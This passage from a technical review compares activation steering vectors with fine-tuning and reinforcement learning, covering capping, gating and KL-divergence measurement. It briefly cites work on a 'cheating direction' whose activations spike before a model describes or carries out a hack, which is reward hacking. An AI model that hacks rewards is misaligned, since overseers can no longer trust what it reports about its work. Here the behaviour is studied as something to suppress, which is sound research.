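| Base policy | 43% | 0 | 6.0 | – |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 80% | 0.403 | 29.8 | 1,152 |
| ReFT | 77% | 0.378 | 16.0 | 9,288 |
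| LoRA | 75% | 0.378 | 32.0 | 46,080 |
| Fine-tuning | 83% | 0.382 | 4.8 | 663,552 |

The chess network predicts the moves of human players. For each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), Poupart and colleagues built a vector from 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the right move. Using one vector raised the log probability of the right move by an average of 0.403 nats, which makes the move about 1.5 times as likely. Using all three at once doubled the average gain to 0.804 nats, but the KL divergence rose to 0.69 nats. By the quadratic formula, the KL divergence would be about 0.3 nats if the three vectors had unrelated effects and 0.9 if they had identical effects, so their effects overlap a good deal.

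These results show that one vector can compete with much larger adaptations at the same KL divergence, but not that it is generally better. On a chess network trained to imitate weaker players, Policy Gradient Steering had the smallest single-tactic gain of the four methods. The football results varied widely between matches, with a standard deviation of 16 passes for steering, and depended heavily on the discount factor. In a separate run, steering raised the average from 7.4 passes to 29.8 with a discount factor of 0.25, but only to 8.4 with a factor of 0.9.

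The fine-tuning baseline is also a simplified version of the full KL-regularized procedure. It maximized the same reward, but set the KL divergence by rescaling the weight change after training instead of using a penalty. In the grid and chess experiments, it made only three updates, all on a fixed batch.

### Addition, capping and flooring

Once v has length 1, the inner product q = v·a measures how far an activation a already extends along it. Meek and colleagues compare three operations on this projection:

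- **Addition** replaces a with a + s·v, so q becomes q + s.
- **Capping** replaces a with a − max(0, q − τ)·v, so q becomes the smaller of q and τ.
- **Flooring** replaces a with a + max(0, τ − q)·v, so q becomes the larger of q and τ.

If one token's activation has a projection of 5 and another's has a projection of 1, a cap of 3 subtracts 2v from the first activation and leaves the second unchanged.

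| Operation | Projection 5 becomes | Projection 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with s = −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Cap at τ = 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor at τ = 3 | 5 | 3 |

A cap leaves most tokens unchanged when the unwanted behavior appears as brief spikes and the threshold lies above the usual values. Meek and colleagues observed that projections on the cheating direction were particularly volatile just before the model described or carried out a hack. A cap cuts off such spikes, while addition shifts every token, including those that need no correction. However, a cap with a low enough threshold would also edit nearly every token.

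The terminology is inconsistent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced the term "activation capping" for enforcing a minimum, which Meek and colleagues would call a floor. Its vector runs from role-played characters to the model's usual assistant persona, and the edit raises activations that fall too far toward the characters. The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections in a large sample of responses. Such thresholds depend on the calibration data, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages.

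Capping also makes steering more like LoRA. Above the threshold, the edit is −(v·a − τ)·v, so its size depends on the activation, as it does in a rank-1 LoRA. Results with a capped vector therefore don't show what adding a constant vector can do. Meek and colleagues trained separate vectors for capping and addition, optimizing each under the operation it would later be used with.

### Choosing layers and tokens

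Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors. They chose the layer using the same 50 test questions per behavior that they used to report the effects, so the reported effects are probably slightly too large. They also used the same multiplier at every layer, and acknowledge that this could have skewed the choice. Meek and colleagues instead chose layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B because its activations best distinguished cheating from declining, but steering may change the behavior more at a different layer.

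Setting the strength by KL divergence makes layers easier to compare. In the chess experiments, with the same 0.1-nat budget, a steering vector gained 0.417 nats in the first of six blocks and 0.152 in the last. Fine-tuning only the first block gained 0.351 nats, less than steering there, while fine-tuning only the last gained 0.233, more than steering.

Some interventions need to be applied at several layers. *The Assistant Axis* found capping useful only at several layers at once, and chose 8 adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained reward-based vectors one layer at a time. Most of these single-layer vectors improved on the base model, but with ordinary sampling none did as well as using vectors at all layers.

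Methods also differ in which tokens they edit. CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, BiPO adds it at every position, including the prompt, and Meek and colleagues edited only the model's reasoning tokens. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that editing fewer, better-chosen tokens could give more effect for the same loss of text quality. Sequence KL adds up over the response, so an edit repeated at every generated token can produce a large total even when the KL at each token is small.

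### Letting the input set the strength

A fixed strength treats every prompt as if it needed correcting. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a method first released in December 2025, multiply the strength by a gate g(a) between 0 and 1. When the underlying operation is addition, the edit becomes

a + g(a) · s·v, with g(a) = σ(θ·a + b).

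The gate is a logistic classifier, trained separately for each layer to distinguish text that needs steering from text that doesn't. The toxicity experiment used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences to define the direction, and another 32 non-toxic sentences as controls for the gate. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a classifier could separate the sentences using features that differ only by chance, so the method first reduces the activations to five dimensions.

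On Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with CAA and 9.8% with gated CAA, under the same limits on the loss of fluency and knowledge. Adding the gate to CAA also reduced toxicity on the two smaller models tested, though only from 4.5% to 3.5% on Gemma 2 2B. These experiments did not compare steering with fine-tuning.

They also steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the model with ungated CAA began writing about programming code. With the gate, it told a story about an old man and his children, even at twice the nominal strength. If the classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart, its output stays near 0.5 and the method reverts to roughly uniform steering.

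### What the vector optimizes

A difference-in-means vector is computed without maximizing a reward or evaluating the steered model's output, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the largest possible change in behavior for a given KL divergence.

When a steering vector v is trained on the KL-regularized objective J, the derivation of the exponential tilt p* still applies, so maximizing J over v selects the steered model p_v with the smallest KL(p_v ‖ p*). Fine-tuning has the same target but adjusts far more parameters, and can usually get closer to it. Flaws in the reward affect both methods. BiPO aims for the same kind of target using stored preference pairs, whereas Meek and colleagues use a loss that fits particular sentences and has no KL term.

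CAA and reinforcement learning differ in both their objective and their number of parameters, so comparing them can't show which of these caused a difference in results. Panickssery and colleagues compared CAA with supervised fine-tuning on answer letters, which provides little evidence about training with a reward and a KL penalty. A cleaner test would be to train a vector and the full weights on the same reward with the same KL weight β, because the two methods would then differ only in which changes to the model they allow.

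## Checking whether a fixed vector can reproduce the effect of training

A plain steering vector does not depend on the input, so it can match training exactly only if training shifts the activations the same way on every input. It may still come close, and a developer who can get most of the gain from a few vectors has less reason to change billions of weights.

### Small weight changes act like activation shifts

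Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the two kinds of change inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. In most current models it computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h),

where h is the incoming activation, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small shift Δh in the activation changes the output by about

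W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ].

Small changes ΔW_d, ΔW_g and ΔW_u to the three weight matrices change it by about

ΔW_d m + W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ].

The expressions in brackets have the same form, except that the shift gives W_g Δh and W_u Δh where fine-tuning gives ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. The remaining term, ΔW_d m, comes from changing the MLP's last matrix, and a shift before the MLP produces no matching term. A shift after the MLP can account for this term because it acts directly on the output.

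To reproduce the effect of the weight changes exactly, a single activation change Δh would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h, and these equations usually have no common solution. The best Δh also depends on h, so the argument supports edits that vary with the input more than it supports a fixed vector.

A shift right after the MLP still does not capture how training changes attention. It also leaves out the skip connection, which carries a layer's input past attention and the MLP and adds it back at the end. In a small Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend steering at the end of the layer (the "post-block output"), where an edit can correct for changes in both attention and the MLP. They prove that an edit there can also imitate one made right after the MLP, as long as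 the MLP mostly preserves which inputs have similar activations.

Even an input-dependent edit at the best site can't do everything that training can. In a one-number version of their example, a layer computes x + F(x), where x is the skip connection's value and F(x) is the MLP's output, which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Change to the layer | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
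|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Train the MLP's output weight: x + αF(x) | 1 + α | −1 |
| Scale the layer's output: b(x + F(x)) | 2b | −b |
| Add a constant: x + F(x) + c | 2 + c | −1 + c |

Training this one weight never changes the output for −1. Scaling the layer's output keeps the two outputs in the same ratio, and adding a constant keeps their difference at 3. Training and scaling together can produce almost any pair of outputs. The formulas above hold only for small changes, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence may not hold for large ones.

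The experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with no reward and no KL penalty. Averaged over six reasoning tasks, the steering method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. But its edit is low-rank and depends on the input, like LoRA's. With one fixed vector per layer instead, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. The largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, which involves evaluating long nested expressions.

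Another experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on grade-school mathematics. The input-dependent edit raised accuracy from 10.2% to 84.3%, and LoRA reached 81.5%. The model had already been trained to reason, so its low starting score suggests that much of the gain came from learning the expected answer format, which is probably easy for either method.

Because training and steering can express different functions, Adila and colleagues tried combining LoRA with their steering method under supervised fine-tuning. At first this helped little, since both parts learned nearly the same change. Forcing their outputs to be orthogonal raised Gemma 3 1B's score on grade-school mathematics from 22.8% to 24.4%. Compared with a single, slightly larger LoRA, the orthogonal combination scored higher in five of nine cases, by at most 0.6 points, and scored 5 points lower in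 one. These results give little practical reason to combine the methods, although the theoretical advantage is real.

### Computing a vector from trained weights

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a finished LoRA update and convert it into a vector. They multiply the update by a strength s, so that s = 0 is the base model and s = 1 is the fully adapted one. The activation h(x, s) at a chosen layer then depends on both the prompt x and s. For small s,

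h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h(x, 0)/∂s.

The derivative is a direction in activation space, but it differs between prompts. Averaging it over many prompts gives the steering vector.

This procedure has two sources of error. The activation may not change linearly with s, which causes an error that grows with s², and the average derivative may be wrong for a particular prompt. Kunda and colleagues bound both errors using second derivatives of the activation. They also add trained correction matrices to the LoRA updates to keep these derivatives small, a method they call HeRD-Merging.

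They tested the vectors on three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. For each style they trained adapters for three small open models by supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 responses written by GPT-5.5. They then used a classifier to measure how often the outputs showed each requested style, alone or combined with others. Linear-AcT, the strongest of the existing steering methods they tried, applies an input-dependent map to the activations.

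| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Sophisticated language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.1% | 45.8% | 44.1% | 30.3% |
| First-order vectors | 19.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| The merged adapters themselves | 74.8% | 94.4% | 70.6% | 79.9% |

The adapters acted at every layer and the vectors at only one, so the table probably exaggerates how much the conversion loses. Still, the vectors lost most on analogies, and a good analogy depends on the topic, while bullet points look much the same whatever the question. Results also varied by model, with the vectors producing analogies 42.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.5% on Gemma-4-E2B. Most of the advantage over other steering methods also comes from Qwen, where the margin over the best competing method was 39.3 points, compared with 3.3 on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Gemma.

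### The best single vector is a weighted average

A developer can fit a vector to a trained model's outputs instead of converting weights. This is a form of distillation, with the trained model as the teacher and the frozen base model plus the vector as the student. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* derives the conditions under which one fixed vector can reproduce the teacher's outputs well.

A context x is a prompt plus the text so far. Let t(x) be the difference between the teacher's logits and the base model's in that context, and let the matrix J_x describe how the logits respond to a small change in the activation. Adding v moves the logits by about J_x v, so the remaining error is J_x v − t(x). For small errors, the KL divergence of the student from the teacher is

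KL ≈ ½ (J_x v − t(x))ᵀ F_x (J_x v − t(x)),

where the Fisher matrix F_x gives more weight to logit errors that change the teacher's probabilities more. Now let Δ(x) be the activation shift that would work best in context x alone. Averaged over contexts, the loss becomes

L(v) ≈ ½ · average of (v − Δ(x))ᵀ G_x (v − Δ(x)) + C, with G_x = J_xᵀ F_x J_x.

This is a weighted least-squares problem. The solution is the vector closest overall to the shifts that each context needs, with more weight on contexts where the output is more sensitive. The constant C is the part of the teacher's change that no shift at this layer could produce.

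If all contexts are equally sensitive, the best vector is the plain average of the needed shifts. The share of the squared error it removes, leaving C aside, is

ρ = (squared length of the average shift) / (average squared length of the needed shifts).

Suppose two equally common contexts need shifts of 1 and 3. The best constant shift is v = 2, which reduces the average squared error from (1 + 9)/2 = 5 without steering to 1, an 80% reduction. If the contexts instead need shifts of +1 and −1, the best constant is 0, which doesn't reduce the error at all. If one context is more sensitive, the best constant moves toward the shift that context needs. In the first example, if error in the context that needs 3 counts three times as much as error in the other, the best constant is 2.5.

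If every needed shift were ten times larger, the recovery would still be 80%. A bigger change is therefore not inherently harder for a vector to copy, although the approximation becomes less reliable as the shifts grow.

The theory doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning produces a consistent shift. Under the exponential tilt, a token gains probability in a given context if it makes success more likely there. A fixed vector captures this well only when similar tokens help in many contexts and similar activation shifts promote them. The recovery ρ measures squared error, and the paper warns against reading it as the share of a benchmark gain.

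### Fitting vectors to trained language models

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* used five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a teacher from each base model on mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers. They used either GRPO with β = 0.001 or DAPO with no KL penalty. They then froze the base model and trained one vector at each of 16 layers to match the teacher. For Qwen3-4B, this meant training 40,960 numbers, about 0.001% of the model's size.

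The vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on the training problems for most tasks when the steered model wrote the text used for distillation. Recovery was similarly high on evaluation problems when the teacher wrote the text. All the rewards came from automatic checks, so the result may not extend to a chatbot trained on a learned model of human preferences.

Recovery was much worse with teachers that did not come from reinforcement learning on the same base model, and some of these runs collapsed. The researchers also trained on long mathematical solutions by larger models, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and vectors did about equally well with a teacher close to the student, but with a distant one, full fine-tuning did best and vectors worst. This is probably because a distant teacher requires corrections that vary more between contexts. But these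 teachers differed from the student in several ways, including size, training data and reasoning style, so the experiment can't establish whether distance itself causes the failure. According to the theory, a vector need not fail just because the teacher is distant.

When the researchers edited one layer at a time, fixed vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly in late ones, while LoRA and full training of the same layer worked at every depth. Gradients were about as large in late layers as in early ones, so a weak training signal does not explain why the vectors worked poorly near the output.

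A better explanation is that later layers can turn a fixed shift into different effects on different tokens, and a shift added near the output has few layers after it to do this. Decoding the late-layer vectors into vocabulary supports this explanation. From about layer 26 onward, these vectors increasingly promoted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Such words help when the model should reconsider a step, but a fixed vector promotes them at every position.

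The researchers then added a gate much like the one Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used, replacing the fixed vector b with

b · σ(a·h),

where h is the activation and training adjusts a along with b. The gate improved the score at all four late layers they tested and brought the output probabilities closer to the teacher's. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant coefficient did not help, so the improvement came from the dependence on the input. In late layers the coefficients clustered near 0 and 1, which means that the model learned to switch the vector on for some tokens and off for others. Combining 16 such gated directions brought performance close to full training of the layer.

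More than one vector can recover the gain from training. On science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained eight sets of vectors one after another, requiring each set to be orthogonal to all earlier ones at every layer. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth 62.0%. Two developers may therefore find working vectors that point in completely different directions.

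The useful vectors lay mostly outside the directions in which the base model's activations vary most. On four science topics, 1–2% of a vector's squared length lay in the tenth of directions with the highest variance, compared with 10% for a random vector. The study also uses movement into these high-variance directions as an early warning that a training run may collapse.

### Copying trained image and video generators

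The most detailed test uses image and video generators, which turn random noise into an image or video over a series of steps. At each step, a transformer predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* took eight public models that other developers had trained with policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and fitted vectors that make the original generator predict the same velocities as the trained model.

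The vectors vary by layer and between the early and late steps, but are the same for every prompt, token and random seed. In models that make one prediction with the prompt and another without it, each prediction has its own vectors. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) has 188 vectors containing about 290,000 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they are fitted to reproduce. The fitting objective contains no reward.

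Another version, difference-in-means, adds the average difference between the trained model's activations and the base model's. The table gives the share of the trained model's reward gain that each version recovered. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are models that predict human preferences.

| Base model | Reward used in training | Averaged change | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, with KL penalty | 61.0% | 90.8% |
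| SD3.5-M | PickScore, without KL penalty | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Legible requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The fitted vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the trained model's gain on all six image models. A share above 100% is possible because the fit matches velocities, and the remaining mismatch can raise or lower the reward. On composition prompts that the base model had failed with three other random seeds, the vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain.

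Averaging the observed differences in activations did much worse than fitting the vectors, especially for legible text and composition. This is consistent with the least-squares result, in which the best vector is an average of the shifts needed to reproduce the teacher's output, not of the observed differences. Much of an observed difference may have little effect on the output, or an effect that depends on other changes made by training. For PickScore, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. For legible text, they mostly pointed the wrong way, since the fitted vectors kept 96% of the gain after their components along the averaged vectors were removed.

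The two PickScore models allow a rare comparison of training with and without a KL penalty. The model trained without the penalty gained slightly more reward (1.69 points versus 1.56), and its vectors recovered a slightly larger share of that gain. The difference in recovery could be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Still, there is no sign in these results that a KL penalty makes the effect of training easier to copy with a vector.

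The vectors reproduced the harmful effects of training as well as the increase in reward. Both PickScore models produced less colorful and less varied images than the base model, and so did the base model with their vectors added.

| Share of the base model's value that remained | Trained with KL | Its vectors | Trained without KL | Its vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color variation | 55.0% | 54.2% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
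| Variety among images for one prompt | 51.7% | 52.2% | 45.6% | 45.7% |

In these two runs, the KL penalty was associated with smaller losses, though variety still fell by almost half. Distilling a trained model into a vector probably won't avoid the model's side effects.

### How a constant shift affects each prompt differently

It may seem strange that one constant vector can make a model write whatever words a prompt requests. The explanation in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* is that the frozen layers supply the details. In SD3.5-M, each image token divides its attention between the image and the words of the prompt. Suppose it gives the words a share m, and steering shifts the keys of all text tokens (the vectors that determine how much attention they attract) by the same δ. The new share m′ then satisfies

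m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ/√d),

where q is the image token's query vector and d is its length. Take two image tokens that each give the words 20% of their attention. If q·δ/√d is 0.69 for one of them, its share rises to 33%. If it is −0.69 for the other, its share falls to 11%. The same shift has opposite effects because the two tokens have different queries.

The researchers replaced the text keys and values that image tokens attend to with those of the unsteered model, leaving everything else steered. Only 20.5% of the gain in legible text and 10.5% of the PickScore gain remained. The same replacement in the trained models left 26.4% and 24.5%, so steering and training both appear to affect the image largely through the text keys and values.

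Vectors were less successful at copying supervised fine-tuning than reinforcement learning. The supervised method tested was DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a new subject from a few example pictures. For six fictional people, vectors recovered 68–83% of DreamBooth's gain in facial likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81–91%. The vectors reproduced a person's general appearance but not their exact identity. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size usually had no detectable advantage over the vectors, and on Wan2.1 it did worse.

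Reinforcement learning may mainly draw out what a model can already do, which a fixed vector can also do, while learning a new face requires new information. This interpretation is plausible, but the comparison changed both the training method and the task. Reinforcement learning that taught something new might be just as hard to reproduce with a fixed vector, and supervised fine-tuning on a familiar style might be easy.

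### Training the vector directly on the reward

A fitted vector copies a solution that training has already found. A more direct test would train the vector and the full weights on the same reward. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* comes close to this. The researchers trained vectors for SD3.5-M, starting from zero, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that had produced the two trained models. The vectors reached 103.6% of the trained model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% on legible text.

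Twenty-five people then compared the images in pairs. They preferred the steered images to the base model's 62–65% of the time, but chose about evenly between the steered images and those from the models with trained weights. Raters therefore could not detect the extra 4% or so of reward. The experiment shows that the vectors had enough capacity to reach the full gain, so the fitted vectors fell short because of how they were fitted.

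*Small Vectors, Big Effects* gives corresponding evidence for language models. The researchers trained all-layer vectors on Sinii and colleagues' mathematics reward, without a KL term. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampling at random from its probabilities | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Base model, always taking the most likely token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
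| Vectors at all layers, sampling | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, sampling | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors recovered 97% of the gain on Qwen and 96% on Llama, measured from the base model with sampling. But on Llama, the base model achieves two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning if it always picks the most likely token. Measured from that stronger baseline, the vectors recovered 4.3 of the remaining 4.9 points, or 88%. Much of the gain from both methods on Llama may therefore have come from reducing randomness, which requires no steering or training.

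A single vector trained only at Qwen's last layer raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with the base model unchanged, produced about three-quarters of that improvement. On Llama, the last-layer vector similarly made the model more likely to begin with "Step", though the effect was smaller. Vectors in middle layers did considerably better (up to 40.1% on Qwen), and the study does not fully explain how they work.

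The effect of a trained vector also depends on the weights of the model it is added to. Vectors trained on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse. A developer who updates a model should expect to retest its steering vectors and may need to retrain them.

### The same reward from different distributions

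Two models can get the same reward with very different outputs. Suppose the base model that solves a problem 20% of the time spreads its successes evenly over ten solutions. The exponential tilt at β = 1 raises the success rate to 40% and keeps all ten solutions equally common, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the base model. A steered model could also succeed 40% of the time but always with the same solution. It would recover 100% of the reward gain, but its KL divergence would be about 1.04 nats, more than nine times as large.

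The image experiments show a milder version of this. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* measured how much the vectors reduced the squared difference in velocity between the base and trained models. For PickScore, the reduction was 88.4%, close to the 90.8% recovery in reward. For legible text, it was only 68.9%, although the vectors recovered 94.4% of the reward. The remaining 31.1% of the difference might be irrelevant noise from training, or it might affect something the reward does not measure. The close match in color and variety is reassuring for PickScore, but the researchers checked those properties only for the PickScore models.

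They also tested whether vectors would fit any weight change equally well. When they replaced the trained updates with random ones that changed the velocity by a similar amount, the vectors removed 44.0% and 32.6% of the squared difference, about half as much as for the corresponding trained updates. The change from reinforcement learning is therefore unusually easy to express as a constant shift, though not completely.

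Average scores on language benchmarks can also hide differences. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the vectors and full fine-tuning were 0.9 points apart on average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the 2024 AIME competition, however, full fine-tuning scored 30.0% and the vectors 18.9%, while on the 2025 competition the vectors scored 17.8% and full fine-tuning 13.3%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so some of this is noise. But two models with similar averages may solve different problems, and even if they solve the same ones, their solutions could be quite different.

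## Measuring how far each method moves the model

Two models can earn the same reward at very different distances from the base model, so a fair comparison needs both reward and distance. Researchers usually plot KL divergence on the horizontal axis and a measure of behavior, such as average reward, a success rate or a judge's score, on the vertical axis. Each steered or trained model is one point. Raising the steering strength s from zero traces one curve, and training with several values of β, or saving the model at several stages of training, traces another. At any given KL divergence, the method with the higher curve has changed the behavior more. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes such plots as the customary way to compare alignment methods.

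Comparing methods by their gain per nat is misleading unless their KL divergences match. For the base model that succeeds 20% of the time, the exponential tilt at β = 1 gains 20 percentage points with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, or about 180 points per nat. At β = 0.5 it gains 45 points with a KL divergence of 0.47 nats, or about 95 points per nat. Both tilts are optimal for their KL divergence, and the first looks twice as efficient only because it moves less far from the base model.

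A fair curve for training also requires runs with more than one value of β. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a KL penalty and plotted its reward against KL divergence. Runs with a larger β reached the same reward at a lower KL divergence. The least efficient runs used a faulty estimate that imposed no penalty. Ideal solutions for different values of β would all lie on the tilt's curve, but real training also makes changes that don't increase the reward, and a weak penalty doesn't remove them. A plot with only one run at a small β therefore makes training look worse than it can be.

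### Sequence KL and reference-prefix KL

A response has many tokens, and the KL divergence at each one depends on the text before it. Let y<t stand for the response up to position t. Sequence KL is the divergence over whole responses, and it splits into a sum over positions:

sequence KL = Σ_t E_p [ KL( p(· | y<t) ‖ p0(· | y<t) ) ],

where E_p averages over text that the changed model p writes. Reference-prefix KL uses the same token-level divergences but averages them over text from the base model:

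reference-prefix KL = Σ_t E_p0 [ KL( p(· | y<t) ‖ p0(· | y<t) ) ].

To estimate sequence KL, a developer samples responses from the changed model, runs both models on them, and computes the divergence between the two full next-token distributions at each position. The developer then sums the divergences over positions and averages the sums over responses and prompts. Adding up ln p − ln p0 for the sampled tokens also works but is noisier, as it is in training. To estimate reference-prefix KL, the developer samples responses from the base model instead and does the rest the same way. This takes less compute when there are many steering strengths to test, because the same base responses can be reused for all of them.

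Training logs may contain other estimates of the divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists k2, which is half the square of ln p − ln p0. It mentions a recommendation to use k2 in training because of its gradient, but k2 is slightly biased as a measurement. For the "Yes" and "No" token probabilities used earlier, it averages 0.207 nats when the true divergence is 0.192.

The two KL measures differ because an intervention changes the text that later tokens are conditioned on. In the earlier example, the base model starts with A or B equally often, then succeeds 40% of the time after A and never after B. At β = 1, the tilted model starts with A 63% of the time, and its second step differs from the base model's only after A. The divergence is 0.033 nats at the first token and 0.121 nats at the second step after A. Sequence KL weights the second step by how often the tilted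 model starts with A, which gives 0.033 + 0.63 · 0.121, or 0.109 nats. Reference-prefix KL uses the base model's frequency instead, which gives 0.033 + 0.5 · 0.121, or 0.094 nats.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a chatbot starts 1% of its replies with "Actually", and an intervention raises that share to 50%, which contributes 1.61 nats at the first token. Suppose also that the rest of the reply diverges by 3 nats after one kind of opening and not at all after the other.

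| Where the rest of the reply changes | Sequence KL | Reference-prefix KL |
|---|---|---|
| Only after "Actually" | 3.11 | 1.64 |
| Only after other openings | 3.11 | 4.58 |

In the first row, reference-prefix KL barely reflects the change, because the base model rarely writes the opening that triggers it. In the second, it overweights replies that the changed model writes only half the time. Sequence KL is the quantity in the training objective, so it belongs on the horizontal axis of the plot. Reference-prefix KL is a useful second measurement, but comparing one method's sequence KL with another's reference-prefix KL could reverse their order.

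Many steering papers use a third measure, the KL divergence on neutral text unrelated to the behavior, usually with the base model as the first argument. It estimates a side effect and gives little information about how far the model has moved on the prompts relevant to the behavior. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use this measure in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* and caution that two vectors with equal KL on neutral text may disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

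Sequence KL also grows with the length of the response. If an intervention makes answers half as long, sequence KL may fall even though the KL per token is unchanged, so a report of sequence KL should include the average response length.

### Half the variance of the logit shift

For steering just before the output layer, a simple rule connects the edit to the KL divergence. The last activation determines the logits through a fixed matrix W, so adding a vector u to it adds δ = Wu to the logits. To see what this does to the KL divergence, apply the shift gradually, multiplying it by a number τ that rises from 0 to 1. The distribution along the way is

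p_τ = p0 · exp(τδ) / Z_τ,

where Z_τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its divergence from the base model is

KL(p_τ ‖ p0) = τ · mean_τ(δ) − ln Z_τ,

where mean_τ(δ) is the average logit shift under p_τ. As τ increases, ln Z_τ grows at the rate mean_τ(δ), and mean_τ(δ) grows at the rate Var_τ(δ), the variance of the shift under p_τ. Two terms cancel, and the KL divergence grows at the rate τ · Var_τ(δ). Adding this up from 0 to 1 gives the exact result

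KL(p ‖ p0) = ∫₀¹ τ · Var_τ(δ) dτ.

If the edit is small, the variance hardly changes along the way, so the integral is about ½ Var₀(δ), half the variance of the logit shift under the base model. Entesari and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the vector's length.

If success and failure in the 20% example are treated as two tokens, raising the logit of success by 1 multiplies the odds of success by e, as the tilt does at β = 1. The shift is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, so its variance is 0.16, and the rule gives an estimate of 0.08 nats.

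| Logit shift | Same as β = | Success rate | True KL | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | 8.00 |

The estimate is too low at first because the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25 as the success rate approaches 50%. Past 50%, the variance falls while the estimate keeps growing with the square of the shift, so the near-perfect figure for a shift of 4 is a coincidence. The rule is good for comparing small edits, but a developer who wants to place a strongly steered model on the plot has to measure its KL divergence.

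### Why vectors of equal length differ

The variance depends on which tokens the shift affects. Raising the logit of a token with a probability of 50% by 1 gives a variance of 0.25 and an estimated divergence of 0.125 nats. The same shift on a token with a probability of 0.01% gives about 0.00005 nats, 2,500 times less.

For a vector added at an earlier layer, the Fisher formula given earlier, KL ≈ ½ s² vᵀFv, takes the place of the half-variance rule. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use this to show what stays free once the KL divergence is fixed at a budget κ. If g is the gradient of a behavior score with respect to the activation, the change in the score is about

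√(2κ) · (v·g) / √(vᵀFv).

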